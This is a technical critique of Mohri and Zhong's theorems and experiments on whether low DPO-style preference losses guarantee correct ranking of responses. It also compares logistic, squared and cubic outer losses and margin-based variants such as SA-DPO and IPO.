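Even if a developer cares only about putting responses in the right order, a low loss may not be enough. As explained at the start, Mohri and Zhong show this with a pair that every available scoring function scores almost equally. Their general result, Theorem 4.3, concerns bounds of the form

$$\text{excess ranking error} \le \Gamma(\text{excess surrogate loss}),$$

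where "excess" means the amount above the best that the model class can achieve. A useful $\Gamma$ would be close to zero when its input is. The theorem states that if one $\Gamma$ has to work for every possible data distribution, and is continuous at zero, then $\Gamma$ is at least 1 everywhere. Since a ranking error can't exceed 1, such a bound says nothing.

The proof uses a dataset of one pair of responses, in which the second is always preferred and the two scores differ by less than $\varepsilon$ under every function in the class. The theorem assumes that such a pair exists for every $\varepsilon > 0$. It also assumes that some function in the class orders each pair correctly, and that the class contains the function that scores everything as zero. The zero function produces a tie, which the convention $\text{sign}(0) = 1$ counts as a win for the first response, so its ranking error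 is 1. Its loss is $\Phi(0)$, and no function in the class has a loss below $\Phi(\varepsilon)$. Its excess loss is therefore at most $\Phi(0) - \Phi(\varepsilon)$, which goes to zero with $\varepsilon$, while its ranking error stays at 1.

The result holds even if a tie doesn't count as an error, because the assumptions also guarantee a function that puts the pair in the wrong order. Its score difference is also smaller than $\varepsilon$, so its excess loss is at most $\Phi(-\varepsilon) - \Phi(\varepsilon)$, which again shrinks to zero.

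The dependence on a single worst-case pair matters more. If the model can barely separate 5% of the pairs in a dataset, this mechanism can add at most 5 percentage points to the ranking error. Those pairs may also be near-synonyms, whose order has little effect on the quality of the model's answers.

The theorem is also about excess loss, not the loss itself. In their abstract, Mohri and Zhong write that "minimizing the surrogate loss to zero can leave the true ranking error arbitrarily high". This is wrong if it refers to the DPO loss itself. Every pair in the wrong order has a loss of at least $\log 2$, or 0.693, so the share of such pairs can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. If the average loss is 0.07, at most about 10% of the pairs are in the wrong order. But the bound is weak at the losses typical of noisy preferences. At an average loss of 0.6, it allows up to 87% of the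 pairs to be in the wrong order.

Whether the theorem applies to language models depends on whether they must score some pairs almost equally. Mohri and Zhong argue that they must, because language models are continuous functions. But Mohri and Zhong also assume that a model can multiply its logits by any positive number, which conflicts with this argument. If some setting of the model separates a pair even slightly, scaling up the logits separates it by as much as we like. The theorem therefore fits a model with limited capacity to change, such as one with bounded weights, better than one whose logits can grow without limit.

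One of their experiments suggests that near-synonyms aren't hard to separate in practice. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 100 pairs of responses with almost the same wording and meaning. DPO reached an average margin of about 1.70, far from the near-ties in the proof, and their own method, SA-DPO, reached about 6.32.

SA-DPO subtracts a required margin $m$ from the actual margin $u$, so its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-(u-m)})$, with a larger $m$ for pairs that differ more in meaning. Mohri and Zhong attribute its better result on synonyms to a relaxed requirement. However, DPO is the case $m = 0$ and SA-DPO's $m$ is never negative, so SA-DPO's required margin is never smaller than DPO's, and the improvement must have another cause.

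Requiring a margin doesn't give a useful guarantee for the worst-case pair either. Mohri and Zhong's bound for margin-shifted losses includes an extra term for margins that the model can't reach. If the required margin is 1 and the scores can differ by at most 0.001, this term is 0.999 for the logistic loss, so the new bound is almost as uninformative as the old one.

Margins may still help in practice. Mohri and Zhong found that, on the most ambiguous fifth of UltraFeedback test pairs, DPO ordered 59% correctly, SimPO, which requires the same margin for every pair, ordered 65%, and SA-DPO ordered 70%. These results support adapting the margin to the pair, but they don't depend on the theorem or on the choice of penalty.

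### Do the ranking results cover IPO?

Mohri and Zhong's proofs assume that the outer loss never increases as the margin grows. IPO's squared loss, $(u - m)^2$ with a target $m$, violates this assumption because it increases once $u$ exceeds $m$. Mohri and Zhong nevertheless present IPO as having the required margin built in.

The main conclusions still hold for the squared loss, although the proofs need small changes. The negative theorem uses only the behaviour of the loss near zero, where the squared loss is decreasing. The bound for margin-shifted losses requires only that the loss for a pair in the wrong order is at least as large as for a tie, which holds because $(u-m)^2 \ge m^2$ whenever $u \le 0$. A direct calculation also extends the theorem for models that always separate responses by some minimum amount to the squared loss.

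However, the bound can be very loose. With a target of $m = 1$, a model that orders every pair correctly with a margin of 3 has an average loss of 4. Dividing this loss by $m^2$ gives an upper limit of 400% on the model's ranking error, although the true error is zero.

### A comparison of three outer losses

Mohri and Zhong also tested whether steeper losses do better when the model has limited capacity. They limited capacity by fine-tuning models with a small LoRA adapter. They trained for 550 steps on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, with a required margin of 1. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

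| Method | Outer loss | Final ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic | 71.6 ± 1.1% |
| IPO | Squared | 94.5 ± 0.8% |
| Poly-3 | Cubic hinge | 99.7 ± 0.3% |

The experiment varies the outer loss but not the penalty. IPO uses the same log-ratios as DPO, so its advantage here is not evidence for a squared-Euclidean regulariser.

Mohri and Zhong don't state whether they measured accuracy on the training pairs or on new ones. A result of 99.7% on new pairs would be surprising, since the best result in the f-DPO experiments on the same dataset was 67%, although with a weaker model. If they used the training pairs, the test measures how quickly each loss fits the recorded labels, including any mistaken ones.

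The losses also produce gradients of very different sizes. With a required margin of 1 and $\beta = 1$, the slope at the start of training is −12 for the cubic hinge and −0.73 for the logistic loss. Mohri and Zhong report one learning rate for the experiment and credit the cubic hinge's fast progress to its larger gradients, so a higher learning rate or more steps might help the logistic loss close part of the gap. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, the differences between outer losses largely disappeared once $\beta$ was tuned.
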